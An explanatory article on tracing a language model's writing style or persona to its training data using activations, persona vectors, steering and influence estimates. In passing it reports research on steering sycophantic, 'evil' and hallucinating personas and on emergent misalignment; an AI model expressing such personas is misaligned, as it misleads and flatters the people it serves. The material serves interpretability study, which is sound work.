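# Tracing a language model's style or persona to its training sources through internal activations

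## What activation snapshots are and what it means to trace a source

A large language model writes by predicting text one small piece at a time, and it learns its manner of writing from its training text. Tracing a style or persona means finding which part of that text produced it. Researchers can attempt this from the model's finished prose alone. They can also record the numbers the model computes while it reads and writes, and compare them with those a suspected source produces.

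Suppose someone asks a model for an opinion piece about rents, and it returns eight hundred words that regular readers of a well-known columnist take for hers. The piece has her short openings and her habit of arguing against her own position near the end. Did her articles cause this? That question involves several claims, which require different evidence and different degrees of access to the model, access the columnist may not have.

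### Activations and directions

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model holds a vector for that token's position, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers called an activation. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. A snapshot records the activations from a specified model, layer and set of tokens on a given text. If any of those details is missing, the numbers mean very little, because two models, or two layers of one model, may store the same property differently.

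An opinion piece yields roughly a thousand activations per layer, so researchers usually condense them. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) feed the model a prompt followed by a response and average the residual activations over the response tokens. The model need not have written the response. Xiao and Aranguri run responses from two versions of a model through the earlier version, so that both snapshots are in the same space.

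Two such vectors can be compared using their dot product, cosine similarity or projection. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which gives a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on the angle between them. Projection divides the dot product by the length of only one vector, which gives the distance the other extends along it. With an activation $a = (3, 4)$ and a direction $v = (2, 0)$, the dot product is 6, the cosine similarity is 0.6 and the projection of $a$ onto $v$ is 3. Doubling $a$ doubles the projection but leaves the cosine similarity at 0.6. Projection is therefore better for measuring how strongly a trait is present, and cosine similarity for checking whether two changes point the same way.

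Here, a fingerprint is a direction (or a small set of directions) that represents a persona or style, usually the difference between the average snapshots of text with the trait and text without it. Steering means adding that direction to the activations while the model writes, to see whether its behaviour changes. Both rely on what Xiao and Aranguri call an empirically supported regularity, that many high-level behaviours correspond to roughly straight directions in activation space, though a particular columnist's style may not.

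### Where in training a style can enter

Training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. If the columnist's articles were used in training, they are probably in this collection, along with quotations from them, replies to them and imitations by other columnists. Supervised finetuning comes next and trains the model to reproduce example responses to prompts. Preference training then uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected response. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the weights to make the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one.

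The later stages of training can make a model's style resemble an author's without using any text by that author. OLMo 2, an open model family from AllenAI, went through DPO on 378,341 preference pairs. Its developers sampled the responses from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them, and the highest-scoring response became the accepted one. Any style OLMo 2 learned at that stage therefore came from other models' responses and GPT-4o's grades.

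Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at successive stages of training, and comparing them shows what each stage changed. Xiao and Aranguri compared OLMo 2 just before and just after DPO. On 500 ordinary user prompts, the average number of bold-type markers per response rose from about 1.1 to about 6.1, and replies to short greetings such as "Hello" grew from about 20 tokens to about 34. With only the final model, nobody could have told whether these habits came from the preference pairs used in DPO or were there already. The comparison narrows the search to one stage and one dataset, but it doesn't identify which pairs were responsible.

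### Four claims

Someone who says that the model "got it from the columnist" may be asserting any of the following:

1. Representation: the model can represent her style, in the sense that its weights hold enough to recognise it or produce it.
2. Expression: the model is using that style now, in this response.
3. Exposure: her articles were in the training data.
4. Influence: her articles made the difference, and a model trained without them would write less like her.

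When a developer restricts what its model will write, the model may still represent styles it no longer produces. According to Android Authority's *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (2026), ChatGPT began to decline requests for Stephen King's exact style while still writing pastiche of Dickens and Hemingway. Instead of a close imitation, it offered the "hallmarks" of King's style, which it listed as conversational narration, creeping dread, and small vivid details. A model that can list these traits still has at least some representation of King's style, even if it declines to imitate it closely.

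Exposure to a text does not guarantee a usable representation of it either. The historian Laura Beers expects a payment from Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors, and she believes that its model Claude was trained on one of her books. In *Hey Orwell*, she describes asking Claude for an essay in her own style and struggling to recognise herself in the result. She guessed that one book had given it too little to go on. She found its imitation of George Orwell, for whom it had far more material, passable. This is one reader's judgement of a couple of samples, but it is enough to show that a model can be exposed to a writer's work and still imitate it poorly.

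There is better evidence for inferring exposure from recognition. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the writer of a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the writer of 92% of stories by people it said it knew well, but of fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it did not know at all. This is what we would expect if recognition depends on having seen a person's writing in training. In another of the paper's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference, although those reviews had never been public. The model presumably recognised the reviewers from their other writing, perhaps helped by the subject matter. So if a model can name the columnist from her unpublished draft, she has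 reason to think that it saw a good deal of her prose in training, but she can't tell which articles it saw.

Writers who suspect that a model was trained on their work often skip these steps. In *I Didn't Realize How Much AI Chatbots Were Stealing My Work*, published in The New Republic, Monica Potts describes looking herself up on In the Weights, a website that scores how prominent people are in language models. She scored 735, in the top 5 percent, and took this as a measure of how much of her work had gone into training. She then got a response from Google's Gemini stating that it had access to the core concepts of her reporting on poverty. Both results could come from training on her articles or on other people's summaries of them. A chatbot's account of its own training is also generated like its other text, without a log of the training data to draw on.

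The dispute over Grammarly's "Expert Review", a tool that offered feedback under the names of real writers, shows the same leap extended to a claim about what caused the output. A journalist whose name appeared in the tool, writing in PC Gamer's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission* (2026), presumed that the company had scraped its experts' entire bodies of work and fed them to a model. The chief executive of Grammarly's parent company, in a statement quoted in *Grammarly Is Facing a Class Action Lawsuit*, described an agent that drew on publicly available information from other companies' models. On that account, Grammarly may not have trained on any of the writers' work, and a name in a prompt may have been enough to produce the feedback. Bloomberg's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026) reported that the investigative journalist Julia Angwin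 sued over the tool in March 2026. Angwin explains in *Updates from Julia* that her claim rests on New York and California laws against using people's names without consent, so it does not depend on how any model was trained.

### Influence as a counterfactual

Influence is the claim that people usually care about, and it is the hardest to establish because it concerns a model that does not exist. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) puts the question plainly: how would a prediction change if someone altered or removed a training example? For an author the relevant unit is a whole body of work. *GUDA* (2026), which deals with image generators, defines the influence of a group of data by comparing a model trained on everything with a model trained on everything except that group. Carried over to a style, the definition is

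$$\text{influence}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[T(M_{D})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[T(M_{D \setminus S})\big]$$

where $D$ is all the training data, $S$ is the columnist's articles, $M_D$ is a model trained on $D$, $M_{D \setminus S}$ is a model trained on everything but $S$, and $T$ is a score for the trait, such as the average rating that a panel of readers gives to the model's answers on a fixed set of prompts.

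The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over training runs because training involves chance. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the same dataset can yield different models, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Suppose the model with her articles scores 70 for resemblance and a model without them scores 66. If repeated runs on identical data differ by five points, the four-point gap is not evidence that her articles made a difference.

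*MAGIC* (2025) observes that data attribution, as researchers usually define it, predicts how a new model would behave on average after retraining, not how an example affected the specific model at hand. *MAGIC* proposes a separate single-model version in which only the data can vary. The difference is slight, but it matters to someone with a complaint about one particular product. The columnist probably means the single-model question, but most published methods address the question about average behavior.

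The measured influence also depends on which texts $S$ includes. If forty other websites reprinted her columns and $S$ contains only the newspaper's copies, removing $S$ leaves the reprints in place, and the measured influence may be near zero even though her writing shaped the model. Methods that score each example separately and add up the scores can instead overstate the influence, because, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes, they over-count near-duplicates. It is harder to decide whether to include imitators, whose prose has some of her style but none of her sentences. No choice of $S$ is uniquely correct, so anyone who reports an influence has to say which texts they removed.

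Controlled experiments come closest to the definition. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a separate small model on each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text best when its own author had written it, so style identified the source every time. The style of a commercial model trained on all eight authors and many others can't be matched as cleanly to one source.

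*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) comes closer to the columnist's case. Readers with graduate training in creative writing compared AI imitations of celebrated authors with imitations by trained human writers. When the models worked from prompts alone, the odds of these readers choosing the AI text as truer to the author's style were 0.16 to 1. After ChatGPT was finetuned on an author's complete works, the odds were 8.16 to 1. Finetuning clearly changed the output, but it is less clear how much of the change was the author's style, because finetuning also removed the clichés that mark machine prose, and the study had no comparison model finetuned on a different author. ChatGPT may also have been trained on many of these books in pretraining, in which case the experiment measures the effect of further, concentrated training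 on them.

### What each measurement requires

| Measurement | Claim it bears on | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the model's prose with the author's | Expression, and representation if the imitation succeeds | Text outputs |
| Projection of activations onto a fingerprint | Expression | Weights |
| Steering with a fingerprint | Representation | Weights |
| Comparing versions before and after a stage | Which stage changed the expression | Both checkpoints |
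| Searching for the articles | Exposure | Training data |
| Ranking training examples by similarity to a fingerprint | Candidates for influence | Weights and training data, often an earlier checkpoint |
| Influence functions, which estimate influence from gradients | Influence, approximately | Weights and training data |
| Retraining test | Influence | Training data, a starting checkpoint, the training code |

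Text comparison asks for the least. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), for example, builds what it calls fingerprints by running a text through a separate evaluator model, so it needs nothing from the model that wrote the text. (These are statistics of token sequences, a different thing from directions in the writer model's activations.)

The main difficulty is getting from similarity to influence. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Influence* that the fast activation-based scores measure how well training examples line up with a direction before finetuning, and ignore the counterfactual effect of removing those examples. Work on style sometimes assumes that similarity indicates influence. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) had no record of which examples had shaped a generated passage, so its test assumed that influential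 ones should resemble the prompt's source in style. A method can do well on such a test by finding stylistically similar examples, even if they had little influence on the passage.

Retraining avoids that assumption. When Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 preference pairs that ranked highest for a harmful behavior in OLMo 2 and repeated the DPO stage, the rate of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 7.63% to 2.86%. Removing 30,000 random pairs lowered it only to 6.67%. But this test started from the checkpoint just before DPO, so it could not have detected anything the model learned in pretraining, and the columnist's articles are most likely in the pretraining data.

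Few models allow this experiment, because it requires post-training data and intermediate checkpoints. Xiao and Aranguri describe the OLMo family as the only recent, competitive open-source models whose developers release both. Outsiders studying commercial models have text outputs but, as Desai and colleagues note, cannot search the pretraining data. Some of what authors know about models' exposure to their books comes from court cases. Chakrabarty and colleagues recount that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* noted that Anthropic had acquired at least five million books from one pirate library and two million from another. This shows what the company acquired, but not how any one author's books affected Claude's prose.

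## Turning a persona into a direction in activation space

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute a direction in its activation space that represents a persona, even without the training data. The usual method needs a description of the trait, a set of questions and a second language model to act as judge. Researchers call the resulting direction a persona vector.

### The contrastive procedure

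Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built such a vector for altruism. They started from a one-sentence description: altruistic responses emphasise benefiting other people, often to the speaker's own disadvantage, without expecting anything in return. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charitable giving, helping coworkers and volunteering. Sun and Zhang put each of ten short instructions before each dilemma, making 500 prompts. Five instructions asked for altruism, for instance by telling the model to put others' needs first, and five asked for self-interest.

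Sun and Zhang studied Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model with 28 layers. GPT-4.1-mini rated each response for altruism from 0 to 100. They kept a pair only if the response meant to be altruistic scored at least 50 and the one meant to be self-interested scored below 50. This filter removed pairs in which the model had ignored an instruction.

They then ran the responses back through Qwen, recorded the activations at every layer and averaged them over the response tokens. At layer $\ell$ the persona vector is

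$$v^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\left(p_i^{(\ell)} - n_i^{(\ell)}\right)$$

where $S$ is the set of pairs that passed the filter, $p_i$ is the averaged activation for the altruistic response in pair $i$, and $n_i$ is the one for the self-interested response. This equals the mean of all the $p_i$ minus the mean of all the $n_i$.

Suppose a model's activations had only three numbers, averaging (4, 1, 5) for altruistic responses and (1, 1, 1) for self-interested ones. The direction is the difference between these averages, (3, 0, 4). Its length is $\sqrt{9 + 0 + 16} = 5$, and dividing by 5 gives the unit direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). The middle entry is zero because the two kinds of response do not differ there on average.

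Suppose a new response has an averaged activation of (2, 7, 3). Its projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 7 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. The altruistic mean projects to 6.4 and the self-interested mean to 1.4, so the new response is slightly nearer the self-interested end. The 7 has no effect on the result, however unusual that value is. Sun and Zhang use the vector at its full length, which would give 18 instead of 3.6 in this example. Responses still rank in the same order, but results from vectors of different lengths can't be compared.

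A multiplier $\beta$ sets the strength of steering. Starting from the self-interested mean (1, 1, 1), steering with $\beta = 1$ gives the altruistic mean (4, 1, 5), and $\beta = 3$ gives (10, 1, 13), well past that mean.

Studies differ in which tokens they take activations from. *Persona Matters* (2026) averaged activations over the prompt tokens and over the response tokens, and also took them from the last prompt token alone. It used the response average in its experiments. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) instead uses the last token of each example sentence. The response average seems better for capturing a writing style, since style shows over a whole passage. The choice of model to write the contrasting prompts seems to matter less. *PERSONA* (2026) tried small open models in place of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for this step, and the resulting vectors still scored well on a personality benchmark when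 applied to LLaMA-3-8B.

### Choosing a layer and testing the direction

The procedure gives one candidate vector per layer, so 28 for Qwen 2.5-7B. Some researchers test the candidates and keep the one with the strongest or most interpretable effect, while others choose using a statistic such as the similarity between candidates (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026). Sun and Zhang chose layer 20, where they found the effects stable. *Persona Matters* used a layer about halfway through each model, because earlier work had found that steering works best in the middle layers.

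The best layer can also depend on the trait. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) relied on an earlier search that tested every fourth layer. In that search, the best layer for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 20 for most traits but 16 for making up facts. A good layer for steering isn't necessarily the best one for measuring a trait, and few studies check both.

A projection that rises with a trait might reflect something that only accompanies the trait, so researchers also test the direction by steering. Sun and Zhang had Qwen play six economic games. In one, the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to someone who has no say. Qwen gave $15 on average without steering and $55 at $\beta = 3$. Subtracting the vector at the same strength also changed Qwen's reasoning, raising its use of the word "utility" from 0.2 times per response without steering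 to 1.5.

Subtracting the vector was otherwise less effective. Beyond $\beta = -2$, Qwen's offers in two of the games rose again. Sun and Zhang suspect that selfishness is not simply the reverse of altruism in activation space. Their measurements fit this explanation, since responses to prompts with no instruction projected about as low as responses to prompts that asked for self-interest. A low projection may therefore mean only that altruism is absent. Adding or subtracting the vector at high strengths made responses less coherent and less varied, and Qwen occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

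The judge's ratings need checking against behaviour too. Sun and Zhang also built a vector for forgiveness, and adding it to Qwen raised the forgiveness ratings from the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, in every game. But in several games Qwen's choices became less forgiving. After a betrayal in the Trust Game, for example, it wrote about rebuilding confidence while sending smaller sums. The sums are better evidence of forgiveness than the ratings, which Sun and Zhang acknowledge may be circular because the same judge had selected the responses used to build the vector.

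A steering test also needs a control, because a large enough shift in any direction could change what a model writes. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models adapt to cues about their users, computed the direction for a cue in three ways. Removing any of the three resulting directions weakened the model's response to the cue, while removing a random direction had almost no effect.

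### What predicts an unreliable direction

Steering works much better for some traits than for others. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why, using 36 multiple-choice datasets that each covered one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. He gave Llama 2-7B-Chat each question once with the answer that matched the behaviour and once with the other answer, and recorded the activation at the answer token in layer 13 of 32. He computed each vector from 250 questions, then used 500 others to measure how far steering shifted the model towards the matching answer and how often it shifted the model away from it.

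In Braun's datasets, steering vectors had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions when the individual pairs agreed more with one another. Braun measured agreement by the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. If every pair in the three-number example differs by (3, 0, 4), the similarity is 1. If instead half the pairs differ by (3, 12, 4) and the other half by (3, −12, 4), each pair's similarity is only 25/65, or about 0.38. The average is still (3, 0, 4), so the two cases can't be told apart from the vector alone.

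Separation between the two groups was also a good predictor. Braun projected all the activations onto the line through the two means and computed the discriminability index

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the mean projections of the two groups and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are their variances. With the means of 6.4 and 1.4 from the example and a standard deviation of 1 in each group, $d'$ is 5 and the groups barely overlap. With a standard deviation of 5, $d'$ is 1. If the projections follow bell curves, a random self-interested response would then score higher than a random altruistic one about a quarter of the time.

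Both checks need only the snapshots used to build the vector, so they take almost no extra compute. But Braun tested them on a single older model giving single-token answers, so his correlations don't give a threshold for longer prose. He thinks vectors are unreliable when no single direction approximates the behaviour well. More data of the same kind probably wouldn't help much, because in most of the datasets a vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500.

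Braun also built vectors from seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. For the same behaviour, these vectors pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well. This complicates tracing, because two teams could build different vectors for the same trait, both of which pass a steering test, and then rank the same training documents differently.

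### One direction or a subspace

Pham and colleagues point out that a mean difference also misses any trait that changes the spread of the activations without changing their average. For example, a persona might alternate between curt replies, which project to −3 on some direction, and effusive replies, which project to +3, while ordinary replies all project to about 0. Both averages are about 0, so the persona vector has almost no component along that direction.

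Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, represent a persona with several directions. They gave Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 350 maths problems, with and without an instruction to adopt a persona. The six personas were an assistant that uses emoji, one that writes in capitals, one that answers in Chinese, an Indian assistant, a frustrated assistant and one that refuses to answer. Malik and ElSherief averaged the activations over the input tokens and trained a linear classifier to tell the two conditions apart. The classifier's weights $w$ form a direction, which they removed from every averaged activation $h$:

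$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

They trained a new classifier on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. The removed directions make up the persona's subspace. At layer 20, this took 18 to 23 directions in Llama, depending on the persona, and 26 to 36 in Qwen.

These figures depend partly on how the directions are found, so they aren't a count of the separate traits in a persona. Removing the mean difference makes the two averages equal in one step. In the three-number example, both become (0.16, 1, −0.12). A classifier usually finds a somewhat different direction, so removing that direction leaves part of the gap and the search continues. The later directions may also have less to do with the persona. As Malik and ElSherief used more of the emoji directions, the average number of emojis per response rose from 9.5 to 13.5,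 but the later directions increasingly removed information about the content as well.

They then compared the subspace with a mean-difference vector on 150 further problems, scaling the part of the activations inside the subspace up or down. In Llama, this raised the emoji persona's score by 71.4% or lowered it by 54.0%, compared with 30% and 16.7% for the mean-difference vector. However, the vector was better at suppressing three of the six personas (capitals, Chinese and refusal).

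Malik and ElSherief attribute their method's advantage to scaling. A scaled component grows with the strength of the persona already present, whereas an added vector is the same size for every prompt. The comparison changed both the number of directions and whether they were scaled or added, so it does not show that a persona needs twenty or more directions. The subspace also misses some information about the persona. After they removed it in Llama, non-linear classifiers could still detect the persona with 63% to 79% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

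### Where in the network a persona arises

A persona's direction or subspace does not identify the component of the model that produced it. Izawa and colleagues looked for that component among the attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token position to another. They studied six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", meaning chronically helpless. For each, they computed mean-difference vectors at many points inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The persona's direction in the residual stream changed sharply after one attention layer, layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and stayed nearly constant after that.

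Within that layer, they scored each head by the dot product between its contribution to the persona vector and the vector for the whole layer's attention output. In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six personas: heads 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen, and 24, 30 and 32 in Llama.

To test whether such heads matter, Izawa and colleagues prompted Qwen to adopt a persona and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero. Trait scores fell sharply, while zeroing random heads had no such effect. The model stayed coherent and kept its general knowledge. But they zeroed high-scoring heads in layers 15 and 19 as well as layer 20, so the three heads in layer 20 may not account for the whole drop in trait scores.

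They also compared steering at the three heads with steering at four other sites, judging each site by the average trait score it could reach while the judge still rated coherence at 80 or more out of 100. The heads were best in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. In making Qwen humorous, steering at the heads scored 60.7, while adding the vector to the residual stream at the end of the layer scored 17.8.

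Izawa and colleagues call these "Style Modulation Heads", though they tested character traits such as humour and sycophancy, not the style of a particular author. All six personas share the same heads, so locating them does not reveal which persona the model is using, and a direction is still needed for that. The heads may be narrowly localised only in smaller models, since Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several layers of the larger gemma-3-12b-it and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct.

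### What a contrast can pick up by accident

Subtracting two averages keeps everything that differs between them, wanted or not. If altruistic answers tend to be longer, the vector will have a component for length. Averaging over tokens doesn't remove it, because longer answers contain more of what models write late in a response, such as caveats and summaries. The vector will also include language or topic if one set of answers sometimes switches to another language or often mentions charities and volunteering.

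The wording of the prompt is harder to exclude. When the prompt is still in the context, attention carries information from it into the activations of the response tokens, which may then reflect the word "selfless" even if the response isn't selfless. Malik and ElSherief's averages include the persona instruction, and their first classifier may have partly detected the words "uses emoji".

One remedy is to match the two sides. *Persona Non Grata* uses 200 pairs of sentences for each personality trait, matched for length, topic and syntax. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the same sentence on both sides and changes only a descriptor of matched length, for example from a writer whose guidance is reckless to one whose guidance is cautious. Matching topics is harder for an author's style, because authors choose their own subjects.

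That paper also describes a subtler error. An earlier version compared how consistent persona and style directions were across several domains, but built every style direction from the same formal-versus-casual pair, which made style look more consistent than it was. Using 12 different style pairs removed the bias, although style still came out more consistent than persona.

Researchers can also remove a suspected cue afterwards if they can build a direction for it. Suppose the third number in the example tracks only text length, so the direction for text length is (0, 0, 1). Removing the component along that direction from (3, 0, 4) leaves (3, 0, 0), which reduces the vector's magnitude from 5 to 3.

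Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, found that surface cues can account for most of a direction's effect. They built directions for risk-taking in nine ways and compared them with random directions in four open models, on two gambling-style tasks and two questionnaires. Directions built from task-specific instructions, such as to flip as many cards as possible, changed the models' choices clearly more than random directions did in 11 of 16 tests. After they removed directions for surface cues, including a tendency to choose larger quantities, 32% of the effect on choices remained (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%). They note that choosing larger quantities may be part of what the instruction meant, so the subtraction could also have removed some real risk-taking.

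Directions built from descriptions of a risk-taking personality, including one that followed the persona-vector recipe, did worse. Together, they changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but choices in none of 40. This seems to conflict with Sun and Zhang's result, in which an altruism vector changed how much money Qwen gave away. The results may differ because Sun and Zhang instructed the model to recommend generous actions, in dilemmas fairly similar to the games.

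Directions computed from a model's own earlier choices showed the opposite pattern, changing choices in all 16 tests but having little effect on the questionnaires. They kept only 7% of their effect when Kocielnik and colleagues applied them to the other task. A vector labelled "risk-taking" may therefore represent how a model describes itself, a habit in one card game or a preference for large numbers, and training documents that match the vector may share only that trait with the model.

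## Separating an author's style from the subject matter

Researchers can create a contrast for altruism by instructing a model to act altruistically or not, but an author's style is available only in finished texts, where it is mixed with the subject matter. If the columnist writes mostly about housing, the average activation over her articles will reflect rents, ministers' names, the decade and her newspaper's house rules, as well as her habit of arguing against herself. Subtracting the average for general web text would leave all of this in the fingerprint, and the training documents that match it best might be planning reports rather than texts in her style.

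Researchers who identify authors from text alone have struggled for decades to separate style from subject matter. Haining Wang (2026) reviews their evidence in *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*. In one experiment, the accuracy of a classifier that used three-character sequences fell from 100% to 44.6% when the researchers swapped the domains of the training and test texts. On a benchmark meant to test identification across topics, a model that used only content words still scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The use of function words such as "the" and "of" can also depend on topic. In a collection of articles by two Greek newspaper writers, four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with topic.

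Some of what looks like an author's personal style may come from the situation they are writing in. Haining Wang describes the linguist Jack Grieve's argument that columns by two opinion writers from similar backgrounds at the same newspaper differ mainly because each writer chose a slightly different register, a variety of language suited to a situation. A stylistic fingerprint based on someone's columns might therefore fit her private letters badly.

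### Subtracting a neutral version

One remedy is to compare each article with a version that has the same content in a neutral style. As a rough model, suppose the average activations are sums of separate parts:

$$\bar a_{\text{author}} = b + c + s, \qquad \bar a_{\text{neutral}} = b + c + s_0$$

Here $b$ is common to all text, $c$ is the subject matter (including names and period), $s$ is the author's style and $s_0$ is the neutral style. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves $s - s_0$. Real activations are not exact sums of these parts, and $c$ cancels only if the neutral version keeps the content.

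Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a method called StyleVector. They used benchmarks that record what people wrote in response to particular inputs, such as the headlines a user gave to a series of articles. The procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-3.5-turbo writes its own response to each input, without seeing the user's writing.
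2. Llama-2-7B-chat reads each input followed by the user's response, then the same input followed by the neutral response. The average difference between the activations at the last token is the user's style vector.
3. The researchers steer Llama with this vector, at one layer, while it writes something new for that user.

Steering worked best from about layer 15 onwards. Zhang and colleagues scored the outputs by their word overlap with what the user had written. On one overlap measure, ROUGE-L, steering improved on the unsteered model by 25.8% for scholarly titles, 12.8% for paraphrased tweets and only 0.2% for abstracts. On all six tasks, StyleVector also beat both retrieving the user's past texts for the prompt and finetuning a small add-on to the model for each user. The vector took up about 1/1,700 of the add-on's storage.

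Word overlap is a poor measure of style, though, because it increases with shared content and can miss stylistic differences, as Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catch Me If You Can?*. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples gives more direct evidence. A user who wrote headlines about child safety favoured a colon followed by a phrase such as "Tips for" or "What Parents Need to Know". The tokens in the user's old headlines that best matched the vector included the colon, "for", "What" and "Need". When Zhang and colleagues had GPT rewrite those headlines without colons and recomputed the vector, the steered model produced a headline with no colon. Only the form of the old headlines had changed, so this is good evidence that the vector can capture a stylistic habit, at least for this user.

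StyleVector does not fully hold the content fixed, because GPT writes its own response to the same input instead of rewriting the user's text. If the topic is rents, a columnist might write about evictions while GPT's response might cover interest rates, and the vector would include that difference. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their subtraction may not separate style from content as well as it could.

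The neutral texts are also all machine-written. A classifier could tell the users' tweets from GPT's versions at every layer, scoring above 0.85 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, but it may have been detecting human writing in general. The test did not measure whether the activations separate one user from another.

### A direction for each aspect of style

*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) keeps the content closer by rewriting the author's own text. Its method, Aspect-Aware Activation Steering, covers seven aspects of style drawn from rhetoric and literary criticism: tone, diction, perspective, structure, figurative language, syntax, and surface features such as capitalisation.

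For each aspect of style, a language model rewrites a sample of the author's prose four times. Each rewrite should keep the meaning but reverse only that aspect, for example by making figurative phrases literal. Tran and colleagues average the activations over all the tokens of each text and subtract each rewrite's average from the original's. The mean of the four differences is the direction for that aspect.

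The rewrites did not always isolate the intended aspect. GPT-4.1 judged that vocabulary changed most in 98.5% of the vocabulary rewrites, but that structure changed most in only 25.5% of the structure rewrites. It is hard to reorganise an argument without also changing its sentences and tone, so the direction labelled "structure" also captures much besides structure.

Tran and colleagues then compared the aspect directions for 15 target authors in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Every pair had a clearly positive cosine similarity, so the directions shared a component, which they call an authorship backbone. They estimated it with the first principal component, the single direction that accounts for most of the set, and subtracted it. The residuals were on average 63% as long as the original directions, and 60% of pairs now had a negative similarity. In particular, the residuals for perspective and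 structure pointed away from those for syntax and vocabulary.

Some of this conflict comes from removing what the vectors have in common. This leaves residuals that tend to cancel, so many pairs would have negative similarities even if the residuals were noise. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but removing their shared part, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

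The steering tests are more convincing. Tran and colleagues steered with the shared direction plus a multiple of the merged residuals, and scored the output with StyleCAV, a separate model trained to compare style independently of topic:

| Steering direction | StyleCAV score |
|---|---|
| Shared component minus the residuals | 0.153 |
| Shared component alone | 0.267 |
| Shared component plus the residuals | 0.339 |
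| Shared component plus 1.5 times the residuals | 0.359 |
| Residuals alone | −0.166 |

Adding the residuals improved the score and reversing them hurt it, which would not be expected if they were noise. However, these figures come from one development set of Reddit posts and a single automatic measure.

The shared component is harder to interpret because every aspect direction is computed by subtracting machine rewrites from the same human text. The component could therefore partly be the difference between human and machine prose. Tran and colleagues accept that it may reflect the model that did the rewriting.

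The full method merges the directions for figurative language, tone, perspective and structure, giving more weight to large entries and to directions that agree with the others. On Reddit posts with Llama, it scored 0.676 on StyleCAV, compared with 0.552 for a single direction like StyleVector's. With Qwen3-4B, the gap was much smaller, at 0.678 to 0.655.

All of this concerns style transfer, in which the steered model rewrites one person's text to resemble a supplied sample of another's. Tran and colleagues did not try to trace a style to its source in the training data. Researchers compute the directions from text they supply after training, so they can build them even for an author whose work the model has never seen.

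### Telling one novelist from another

A fingerprint used for tracing also has to distinguish its author from other writers. In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) looked for differences between authors in the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with 16 layers. They cut novels into excerpts of 8 to 128 tokens, ignoring sentence boundaries. They then recorded the activation after every layer at each excerpt's last token, the only position where this kind of model can draw on the whole excerpt.

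A linear classifier was trained on the last token's activation from 70% of the excerpts to distinguish George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, then tested on the rest. Accuracy passed 90% for longer excerpts in deeper layers. It was much lower for very short excerpts and in early layers, where that activation contained little information from the preceding words. The pattern was the same in three other small models. Accuracy levelled off once the classifier could use about 16 directions, so a single vector would probably have missed some of the difference between the two books.

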